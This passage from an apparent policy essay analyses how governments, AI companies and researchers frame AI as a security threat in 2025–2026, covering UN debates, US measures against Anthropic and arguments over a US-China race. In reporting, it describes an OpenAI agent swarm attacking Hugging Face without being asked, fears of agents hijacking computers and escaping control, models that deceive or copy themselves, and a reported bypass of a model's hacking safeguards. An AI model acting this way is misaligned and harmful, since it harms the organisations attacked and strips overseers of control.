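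Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI systems have begun to do much of the work of building their successors. He thinks this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second is that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In this part of the essay, he presents AI as a threat to everyone.

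His plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, a commitment Anthropic made at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argues that a coordinated slowdown would allow time for safety work without the companies losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. In the same essay, he warns that refusing to build AI could leave it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". His argument therefore has a second referent object, the democracies, and a second named threat, their authoritarian rivals.

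Anthropic makes the national claim more strongly to American legislators and the public. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a Senate committee, said that AI companies should "put America's national security first". He called access to advanced chips the most important factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic also describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, America defends its advantage in computing power and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese firms catch up and AI makes large-scale automated repression possible.

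The two views are compatible. If the leading developer is careful and its closest competitor is not, its lead gives it time to test its systems, which benefits everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

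The third step needs Beijing's agreement, but a Chinese official who reads the essay learns that humanity is in danger and that the remedy preserves America's lead. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, describing the September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance. The Toda Peace Institute accepts Amodei's estimate of the danger but argues that, if he is right, rules must extend beyond one coalition. It would give a body with wider legitimacy, working with the United Nations, the authority to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems.

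### Before the Security Council

The UN Security Council first met on the risks of AI in 2023. According to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, China said at that meeting that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired another meeting on the subject in 2024. At a session that South Korea convened in September 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the window to shape AI "for peace, for justice, for humanity" was closing, according to UN News' *AI must not decide humanity’s fate, UN chief warns Security Council* (2025).

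On 23 September 2026 France brought AI developers before the Council. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Amodei as saying that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the members, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Bengio, who now co-chairs a UN scientific panel on AI, called the dangers real and imminent and said no Council member could contain the threat alone.

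Their requests were much milder than their warnings. Amodei proposed an agreement against using AI to develop biological weapons, systems for testing models and verifying what they can do, and common standards. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Altman wanted shared ways of measuring capabilities and faster reporting of incidents. He also warned against "doomerism" and recommended a middle path. Bengio went furthest and wanted governments to set up binding international frameworks. Someone could support nearly everything the two executives asked for without believing humanity was in danger, because governments already have testing standards and incident reports for aircraft.

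Under Floyd's distinction between moves and requests, Bengio is making a request, because he cannot carry out what he recommends and can only ask governments to act. Altman and Amodei also need governments for international rules, but they can slow down their own companies immediately. Amodei promised the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. Floyd would count this promise as a securitizing move, but Amodei was promising protection against a danger that his own company helps to create.

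The government delegates responded very differently. Ed Miliband, the British Foreign Secretary, accepted the warning almost in full. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that concern about AI was no reason to pause development or create new global governance structures. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. In a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Shang and Tan (2026) add that Russia's delegate supported human control over AI but wanted each state to choose its own controls. He also insisted that any dialogue be between governments and based on consensus.

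Roe divides securitization into recognizing a threat and agreeing on what to do about it, which explains this better than a count of supporters and opponents. Kratsios objected to the remedy, partly on the grounds that governments cannot govern a technology they do not understand, but he did not tell the Council that AI was safe. The American refusal therefore does not show how seriously the administration takes the danger.

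### Can a company warn the world about its own product?

Altman and Amodei spoke as experts on systems that few outsiders can examine, which gives them positional power in Stritzel's sense. They also had a great deal of money at stake. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft documents for a stock market listing, and that Elon Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion. Musk had written "Dario is right" in support of Amodei's essay.

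The most thorough criticism is Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf believes that Amodei means what he writes, but observes that Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that all of the proposals would help Anthropic, because they would require its competitors to adopt practices it already has. He is especially doubtful about the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators will depend on the AI companies if the companies pay them well, and will eventually apply for jobs there if they don't. He thinks the closer parallel is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

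Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have raised similar doubts about *Policy on the AI Exponential*, another of Amodei's essays. They asked which commercial and political interests lay behind its proposals, and they see a gap between what technology companies say about safety and what those companies want in practice.

An executive who says that his product could harm humanity is speaking partly against his own interest, because he is inviting regulation. Companies that sell dangerous products have usually denied the danger, as cigarette makers did for decades, and people tend to give more credit to a statement that goes against the speaker's interest. But a warning that a product may soon be too powerful to control also advertises the product's power to investors, and by Amodei's own account, the slowdown he proposes would let the leading companies keep their advantage.

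How far an audience should trust Amodei depends on the claim. Sources other than Amodei support the claim that agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, an independent testing organization, investigated the agents' behaviour, and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, described the attack to the Security Council. Karpf cites a writer who questions METR's independence from Anthropic, but even without METR's investigation there is Delangue's account. But the forecast that a swarm could take over the internet within a year rests on Amodei's judgement of how fast the systems will improve, and he has a financial interest in people thinking they will improve quickly.

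Knowing how a system behaves also does not give anyone a special right to decide what the public should do about it. Miliband made roughly this distinction in his speech, according to the text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. He said of the companies that "we cannot ignore them. Because they are right", and then that governments cannot "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". Altman agreed, at least in public, that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

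Bengio told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", because he thinks the race results from their own choices. If he is right, an executive who names AI as the threat leaves out the firms that decide how quickly to build it, which are also part of the danger.

### Three Chinese worries

In China, the first important securitizing actor was the central government, which did not start from a fear of extinction. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In securitization theory, the audience is usually a body such as a parliament, which accepts the threat and lets the government break the rules. Beijing instead needs its audience to act, for example by getting provincial governments to spend money and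 engineers to choose one line of research over another. Zeng traces the security language to old anxieties about Chinese technology, the needs of the regime and competition with other great powers. On this reading, the main danger is falling behind, and developing more AI is part of the remedy.

Zeng thinks the strategy could defeat its own purpose. Security language persuades people at home, but it may make China's AI policy more inward-looking and nationalistic, which would hurt the Chinese industry and its ambition to lead the world.

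The second worry began with ChatGPT. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, describes how the American chatbot's success made Chinese officials anxious about falling behind, and about ideology and regime security. They responded by regulating generative AI (systems that produce text and images) to keep order at home, and by developing China's own systems. Later, the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, alarmed people in the United States. Zeng calls this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. Here the first step was a private company's product release, which suggests that a government can feel threatened by a rival country's progress even when the rival government has done nothing new.

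A 2024 Chinese technical standard shows what regime security means in practice. Its list of the main security risks in AI-generated content, quoted by Wasil and Durgin, begins with incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. An AI service has to suspend a user who enters three "illegal" or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day. Alongside these rules against dangers to the Party, the standard addresses a danger that would worry any government by telling companies to be cautious about models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

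The third worry is loss of control, which Chinese scientists for several years expressed more openly than politicians did. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that the default outcome of an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly improves itself at a runaway pace, would inevitably be catastrophic. Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University warned that AI systems might harm people to defend their own survival. Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for statements that acknowledge extreme risks, so their collection is evidence that prominent Chinese experts hold such views, but not of how many do. They describe the experts who speak of existential risk as an influential minority.

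Chinese leaders have come closer to this language since then. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At the White House on 24 September 2026, he said that China and the United States shared a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Xi did not mention extinction, and "human control" is a broad phrase for a government that also wants to control what chatbots write. Still, he named a danger to both countries that comes from the technology itself.

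### How the two governments talk

The main claims differ in what each speaker wants to protect and in what each speaker asks for.

| Speaker | Referent object | Named threat | Request or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement, 2023 | Humanity | AI | A global priority, with no details |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Humanity | Misused or uncontrolled AI | Red lines and forced shutdown |
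| National Security Commission on AI | The United States | China | Military and defence measures |
| Amodei | Humanity and the democracies | Uncontrolled AI and authoritarian states | Evaluators, slower progress, chip controls |
| US government at the UN, 2026 | American citizens and their way of life | Mainly attempts at global control | National expertise, no global rules |
| Chinese government | The regime and China's position, with appeals to humanity | Subversive content, falling behind, foreign "hegemony" | Content rules, its own AI industry, a central role for the UN |

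Those who spoke only for humanity had no state backing them, while the governments mostly named rivals, or institutions they thought a rival might dominate. This fits Sears's argument that claims about humanity make no progress until the great powers adopt them.

The Chinese government often uses the word "humanity", but usually in another sense. At the Security Council, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called AI "a shared asset for all humanity" and said that it should not become a game for rich countries. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he described the threat as major powers, which he did not name, that want to keep their technological edge through monopoly. Fu treats humanity as the rightful owner of a benefit and objects to how it is shared. An analyst who only searched for the word "humanity" would mistake this claim about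 fairness for humanity securitization.

Kratsios spoke more narrowly, saying that his government's main responsibility was to make superintelligence "benefit our citizens" and to protect their liberty and way of life. He also objected to letting international discussion drift towards global governance. Neither he nor Fu told the Council that AI could end human life.

In his speech, Trump uses "superintelligence" as a more flattering name for AI in general, whereas researchers use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, which they fear losing control of. After his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that artificial intelligence was "poorly and inaccurately named" and that Xi seemed to like the new term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account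 of Xi's opinion.

The two governments then announced the same agreement under different names. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the American version, a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) includes both official texts. The White House announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", but the wording is otherwise nearly identical. Both passages provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, and neither mentions humanity or survival.

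The names don't show that Washington is more frightened than Beijing, because the American one reflects the president's taste and the Chinese one is the ordinary term. Officials' stated aims for the talks are better evidence. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", a phrase that covers terrorists and criminals. By the end of September he was also mentioning autonomous agents that nobody can control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* sets his remarks beside those of Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who presented the talks as a way to make AI good "for all" and wanted the UN to have the central role that Trump had just rejected.

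In November Bessent came closer to Xi's language when he said that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he said the dialogue was meant to protect both states from the risks of AI and prevent misunderstandings between them. Both governments now say that people must stay in control of AI, although Bessent spoke of protecting two countries and Guo of benefits for the whole world.

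## Have governments taken extraordinary measures over AI?

In 2026 the United States government twice used its powers against the AI company Anthropic in ways that had little or no precedent. Officials cited national security, not human survival, as the reason. Under the strictest test of successful securitization, a government must set aside its normal rules and cite the threat as its reason, and these two episodes come closest to passing. Most other official action on AI up to December 2026 relied on voluntary promises or ordinary law.

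### Promises from the companies

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Its stated purpose was to promote innovation and security. It gave officials no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

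In late September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but companies that ignore it risk only embarrassment, not a fine.

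Officials met the signatories again on 3 December, and the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). One purpose of the controls is to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind is a fair description of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. The administration therefore recognizes a danger from AI itself, but it has left the problem to company auditors. Officials also tried to calm people by repeating at the meeting that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat", which is close to the opposite of a securitizing move.

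The Trump administration has also left any slowdown to the companies. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser until earlier in 2026 and supports the idea of slowing down, told executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

### New names and a task force

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, but it still had no power to make a company hand over a model. The change moved some staff and money towards security problems but broke no rules.

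Trump went further in his choice of words, ordering federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Five days later he created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to the announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force's job is "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect Americans' interests. It also coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and religious organizations.

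Putting Jay Clayton, the head of the intelligence services, in charge of AI policy suggests that the White House sees AI as a security matter. Clayton himself called superintelligence a "national security issue" in September, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026), and rejected a pause because other countries would carry on. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high." He therefore sees losing the race as the main danger and more AI as the remedy.

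The Force has no emergency powers, however. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes a coordinating body that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the government should do about them. Presidents often set up task forces, so creating this one was not an extraordinary measure, though it might recommend such measures early in 2027.

### Chips, and the talks with China

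The US government's longest-running security measure on AI is its control of chip exports. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required licences to sell advanced chips to China, on the grounds that China uses them to modernize its military and surveil its citizens. The controls restrain a rival without limiting what American developers can build. They are severe, but they are part of ordinary trade law, with published rules and a licensing office. The government also bargains over them and has allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not the company's best. That would be odd if officials thought the nation's survival depended on keeping such chips out of China.

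The talks that the US and China announced in September have produced very little that binds either government. After Trump and Xi met again in November, at a summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. This covers much more than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so neither government has a text to hold the other to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure might simply follow the machine's recommendations unless somebody defines which decisions humans must make.

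The other items on the dialogue's agenda, such as comparing safety tests and reporting incidents, are sensible precautions between rivals, but they wouldn't stop anyone from training a more dangerous system. Trump has ruled out going much further. In Shenzhen, he called AI "almost completely good". He opposes "anything to control or stifle" it and argues that a slowdown could help Chinese firms.

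### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The first unprecedented measure arose from a contract dispute. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company three days to drop those as well, or he would declare it a supply chain risk. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

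Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and wrote that the company was putting "our National Security in JEOPARDY". Hegseth then told all military contractors to end any business with Anthropic, including non-military work. The Treasury, the State Department and NASA were among the agencies that began to comply within days.

In 2010, Congress passed the law that Hegseth later used, to deal with the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military computer system. Before using it, a Secretary must consult procurement officials, state in writing that no less intrusive measure is available, and explain the decision to Congress. The department's rules also call for a risk assessment by its intelligence office. The government's entire rationale was set out in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced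 their decision. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote the memorandum, now sits on the Super Intelligence Force.

According to Axios's *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer told an appeals court in May that the Pentagon had used the designation instead of a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Urgency is the classic argument for exceptional measures, but the evidence for it here is poor. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act is also hard to reconcile with the designation, because the threat implied that the military could not do without Claude.

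On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. The judge wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to retaliate against critics, and issued a permanent injunction.

A month later the government won a parallel case. Hegseth had designated Anthropic under a second statute, which covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, might manipulate a system. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. It ruled that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures was harmless error, and that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the decision (summarized in Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). The designation was still in force in mid-November, when Herbert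 Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling.

If courts count as one of Roe's formal audiences, this audience was divided. One court rejected a bare appeal to national security, while the other excused the missing steps. Otherwise, the episode looks much like securitization: a president declared the nation in danger, a minister bypassed the usual procedure, and officials complied.

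But the named threat was Anthropic, not AI. Hegseth wanted more freedom to use the technology and objected to a supplier that wanted to restrict it. The Pentagon's file on the case includes a January 2026 essay in which Amodei asked for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The two courts disagree about whether views like these led to the penalty. Either way, in its harshest action against an AI developer, the American government punished the company for insisting on limits.

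### A licence to use a chatbot

The second measure targeted AI models themselves. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic a letter forbidding it to give foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and only selected organizations could use it. The order applied to foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Because the company could not sort its users by nationality at such short notice, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

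Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that foreign intelligence services could use. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with hacking. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration it had reviewed found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it had received only verbal evidence to the contrary.

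Compulsion alone does not make a measure extraordinary. Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline for about a month in 2023 under data protection law, and nobody had to claim that Italy's survival was at stake. The US Commerce Department fairly often sends licensing letters to individual companies, and one stopped Nvidia from selling certain chips to China in 2022.

The June letter went well beyond this practice. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, call it "without precedent" to cite the risk from foreign military intelligence and then require a licence for every foreigner in the world. If the letter controls the models themselves, it is the first measure to do so, since earlier rules dealt with the underlying code or the *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. The department had also issued opinions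 in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that it did not yet have that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

This is the closest any government has come to taking an emergency measure against an AI system because of its capabilities. But the measure lasted less than three weeks and restricted only who could use the models, so Anthropic could still train a stronger one. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted American organizations to use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions, as Sobhan (2026)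 reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

That same day John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. But Fable 5 went back on sale around the world the next day, which governments would not usually allow for a nuclear weapon. A Commerce Department spokesman had described the aim as keeping America "the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", which requires selling AI as well as protecting it.

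The episode probably made later requests harder to refuse. While the controls were still in place, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to. Sam Altman complained mildly that this "isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI's decision was legally voluntary, but its managers had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight. The decision came less than a month after the executive order of 2 June had promised a voluntary system.

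Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute. It objected to the use of an improvised emergency power in place of ordinary law.

### Powers that governments have not used

No government is publicly known to have seized an AI developer or ordered one to stop training a model, and none has put the technology under state or international ownership, as Baruch proposed for atomic plants. The US Congress has not even passed a broad law on AI. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, called on Congress to pause advanced AI development "with urgency" and to ban superintelligence. Few other elected officials have made demands that match the scale of the scientists' warnings. Under Floyd's distinction, her call is a securitizing request, because one representative cannot impose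 a pause or a ban.

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February. Biden had used the same emergency law in 2023 to impose reporting rules, a rather bureaucratic use. Trump revoked the order containing those rules on his first day back in office in January 2025.

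Secrecy orders are harder to rule out. A 1951 law lets American officials forbid inventors from disclosing inventions described in patent applications. Several thousand orders are in force, and the government does not publish what most of them cover. If one of them covered a discovery about AI, outsiders might not find out for years.

The test is also hard to apply to China. Its rules on AI content are formal regulations, so they count as ordinary law. But Communist Party officials can pressure a company without going to court, so it may be hard to say what the government's normal rules are, and therefore when it has broken them.

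### Partly securitized, for the nation's sake

| Measure | Kind | Official reason | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access order, June 2026 | Voluntary | Innovation and security | Lets officials test models |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies' duties to Americans | Restrains AI slightly, through audits |
| Understanding between Trump and Xi | Voluntary and unwritten | Shared risks, misunderstandings | Restrains military AI if both keep to it |
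| British renaming | Ordinary administration | Weapons, cyberattacks and crime | Changes research priorities |
| Super Intelligence Force | Ordinary administration | Keeping America in the lead | Intended to support development |
| Chip controls | Ordinary law | China's military and surveillance | Restrains a rival |
| Ban on Anthropic | Extraordinary, partly unlawful | An untrustworthy supplier | Penalizes limits on military AI |
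| Licences for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Extraordinary in scope | Foreign military intelligence | Restrains rivals, and briefly a model |

AI is partly securitized in the United States, with the nation as the referent object. US officials have named threats to national security, gone beyond their usual powers and persuaded some of the relevant audiences. Those speaking on behalf of humanity have so far made only securitizing moves and requests. None of the measures in the table rests on an official claim that AI could end human life. The two that address uncontrolled AI most directly, the accord and the dialogue with China, are the easiest to ignore.

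Even "partly" may be too strong, because the administration may have been mainly retaliating against one company. Both extraordinary measures targeted that company within four months, and the California judge thought the first was a reprisal presented as a security measure. The request to OpenAI counts against this explanation for the June measure, because OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon. Memoranda showing what Lutnick and his advisers feared on 12 June would settle the matter better than their public statements.

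Later events could change this assessment. If Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to license models, with published criteria and a right of appeal, the improvised control of June would become ordinary regulation. National securitization would be much further along if the department sent similar letters to the other leading developers without waiting for Congress, or if the White House used the Defense Production Act to direct what they build. Humanity securitization would require different evidence, such as a great power imposing a compulsory limit on training on its own companies and justifying it by the danger to people everywhere.

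## Does a security frame hand AI to militaries and speed up a race?

The United States took its extraordinary measures of 2026 in the name of the nation. Critics of national securitization expect such measures to let defence and intelligence officials take over decisions about AI, shut out independent experts through secrecy, and make a rival country the named threat instead of the technology. They also expect the rival to respond in kind and politicians to dismiss regulation as weakness. These effects can occur separately. A government could slow its AI research by classifying it, or race a rival without involving its military.

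### The argument for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee who wrote of defending the "free world", has made the best-known case for treating AI as a matter of national security. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by about 2027 AI would be able to do any job a person can do remotely, a level he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) (Aschenbrenner, 2024). He expected millions of copies of that AI to then work on AI research and produce superintelligence within roughly another year.

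In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate what a lead in superintelligence would mean for war. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress a century of military invention into less than a decade. The side with the lead might even be able to find and disable an enemy's nuclear weapons.

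He also thinks China could close the gap. It can make chips that are good enough, and it has added about as much electricity capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. Its spies could steal the key algorithms or a finished model from American companies with poor security.

Aschenbrenner wants America to lead partly for the sake of safety. Developers may have to stop for six months at the most dangerous moment, or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country two years ahead could do this, but one only two months ahead would probably keep going for fear of losing. He calls a treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. When the United States and the Soviet Union reduced their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained little. If a few months' lead in AI brings complete dominance,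 a state could gain that dominance by secretly breaking an agreement. He would negotiate later, once America was clearly winning, and offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits.

*Parting Thoughts* reduces the doctrine to three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "We need to not screw it up."

The plan assumes that researchers can make superintelligence safe in the time a lead provides, and that the leading country will be willing to use up its lead on that work. Aschenbrenner calls the risks "manageable", but if the safety problem would take decades to solve, no plausible lead is long enough. Lawfare found "several load-bearing leaps of faith" in his timeline and pointed out that he was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis, which gives him a financial interest much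 like Amodei's.

### Futerman's reply

In a 2024 essay that applies Sears's theory, Gideon Futerman accuses Aschenbrenner of presenting a race with China as inevitable when it is a choice. Officials who read that the race is inevitable have a reason to begin one, so Futerman argues that such writing helps create the race it describes. He calls the writing performative. In Austin's terms, though, the effect he describes is perlocutionary because it depends on what readers do next, as when a warning frightens a skater off the ice.

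Futerman counted words to show whose survival Aschenbrenner has in mind. "National security" appears 31 times and "humanity" six. Of seven uses of "existential", Futerman found only one that clearly refers to AI endangering humanity, and three that describe the contest with China. These counts are crude, and Aschenbrenner does warn that new weapons could bring humanity closer to destroying itself than the Cold War did. The scenario that he says most keeps him up at night is better evidence. In it, "China, or another adversary" steals a model that can automate AI research, so he seems to fear the adversary more than the model itself.

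Futerman also finds Aschenbrenner's dismissal of a pause circular. Aschenbrenner rules out a pause because he thinks America must lead, but his argument that America must lead depends partly on ruling out a pause.

His most damaging point is that, to use up the lead, officials would first have to convince the country that its survival depends on staying ahead, and then, at the most frightening moment, convince it to slow down. Futerman cites two cases where the United States kept racing without a serious competitor. American scientists began work on the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, but the project continued after the Allies learned that Germany had none. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap". Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than they had feared, but the United States still deployed about 1,000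 Minuteman missiles. There were other reasons in each case, since the war with Japan was still going on in 1945 and the US Air Force wanted its missiles, but neither lead led the United States to hold back.

A nuclear power that expected a rival's superintelligence to disarm it would also have a strong reason to attack the rival's data centres first. The nuclear power would probably notice a project as large as building superintelligence. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous", at least initially. Futerman concludes that both countries might prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

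The rival may still be dangerous. If Beijing were building superintelligence as fast as it could, an American decision to frame AI as a threat to humanity would not stop it, and falling behind might be disastrous. Futerman shows that national securitization would make cooperation harder, but not that cooperation was otherwise likely, and he says his essay is not a full defence of that claim.

### Who takes charge

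Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security side of relations with China, recommended something similar in November 2024, five months after his essay. Its leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence procurement, which requires suppliers to fill those orders first.

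*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national programme would require, cites Aschenbrenner's essay and the Commission's recommendation together. This shows that later readers connected the two, but not that the essay influenced the recommendation. The Commission's job is to look for dangers from China, so it may well have found this one on its own.

No such programme had taken over American AI development by December 2026. President Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but he gave it to the Department of Energy, and its purpose was to use AI in scientific research.

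Security officials have nonetheless gained authority, and the director of national intelligence notably leads the Super Intelligence Force. But private companies still build the models, and Dubach finds in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that commercial deals and looser export controls have departed from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. A security frame does not automatically put soldiers in charge. In 1946 Congress gave the American atomic programme to a civilian commission, though the commission kept building bombs.

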